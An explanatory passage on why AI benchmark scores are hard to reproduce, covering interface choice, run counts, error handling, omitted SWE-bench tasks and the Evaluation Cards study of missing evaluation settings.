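The choice of programming interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites MiniMax's report of a 23-point difference on τ-bench between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one that most providers support. Some models lose features under the standard interface, so using it for every model may be less fair than it looks. If MiniMax's figure is right, that control would change scores more than most changes of harness do.

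To save money, Epoch AI averaged four runs when it compared providers, although evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times. At a score near 77%, rerun noise gives a four-run average a standard error of up to 1.5 points, compared with up to 0.75 points for a 16-run average. Four runs are therefore enough to detect a provider that lowers the score by 10 points, but not one that lowers it by 2.

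Epoch AI also handled errors differently in this experiment than on its public benchmarking site. In the experiment, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. On the site, it nearly always makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score. Both policies make sense, because a comparison of providers should include their errors, which would only distort a comparison of models.

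Developers don't always run the full test. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Those tasks account for 4.6 percentage points of the score, so a model that solved 70% of the other 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

### What published results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often published results include the details recommended in guidance. They combined existing databases into a collection of about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their reproducibility check relies mainly on the temperature, a related sampling setting, the maximum output length, the prompt template and the reasoning settings.

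| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric missing at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Typical (median) completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Metrics reported by several organisations whose scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

Developers' own reports had the largest gaps. When a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a result, the developer's records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluator's contained 16.6% of them.

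Some of these settings may be in a paper or code repository but not in the databases. The 96.5% is therefore a better measure of what readers can't easily find than of what evaluators didn't record. The test is strict, because a result fails if any one of the five settings is missing. But a result could pass without reporting the harness version, memory limit or total token budget, which often matter more for agents than temperature does.

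The 98.2% may be the most worrying figure, because comparing independent results is one of the main ways to discover an unlisted factor, and most pairs of model and benchmark have no independent results to compare. When several organisations did report results for the same pair, the results often disagreed. But popular benchmarks and disputed scores may attract more retests, so the 51.9% can't be applied to the other pairs.

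Reuel and colleagues doubt that longer checklists would solve the problem. Checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work that developers have done for other documents, and have not been widely adopted in the past. Their system, Evaluation Cards, fills in what it can from existing records and accepts incomplete entries. They based it on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

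This approach is more likely to spread than one that depends on people filling in forms, but it can recover only what someone has recorded. It also leaves pilot runs and commitments made before testing to other systems, such as preregistration. A complete card could therefore omit how many prompts an evaluator tried before choosing one, and the score it describes could still be several points higher because of luck. Evaluation software could partly fix this by automatically saving every tuning run and publishing the number of attempts next to the final score.
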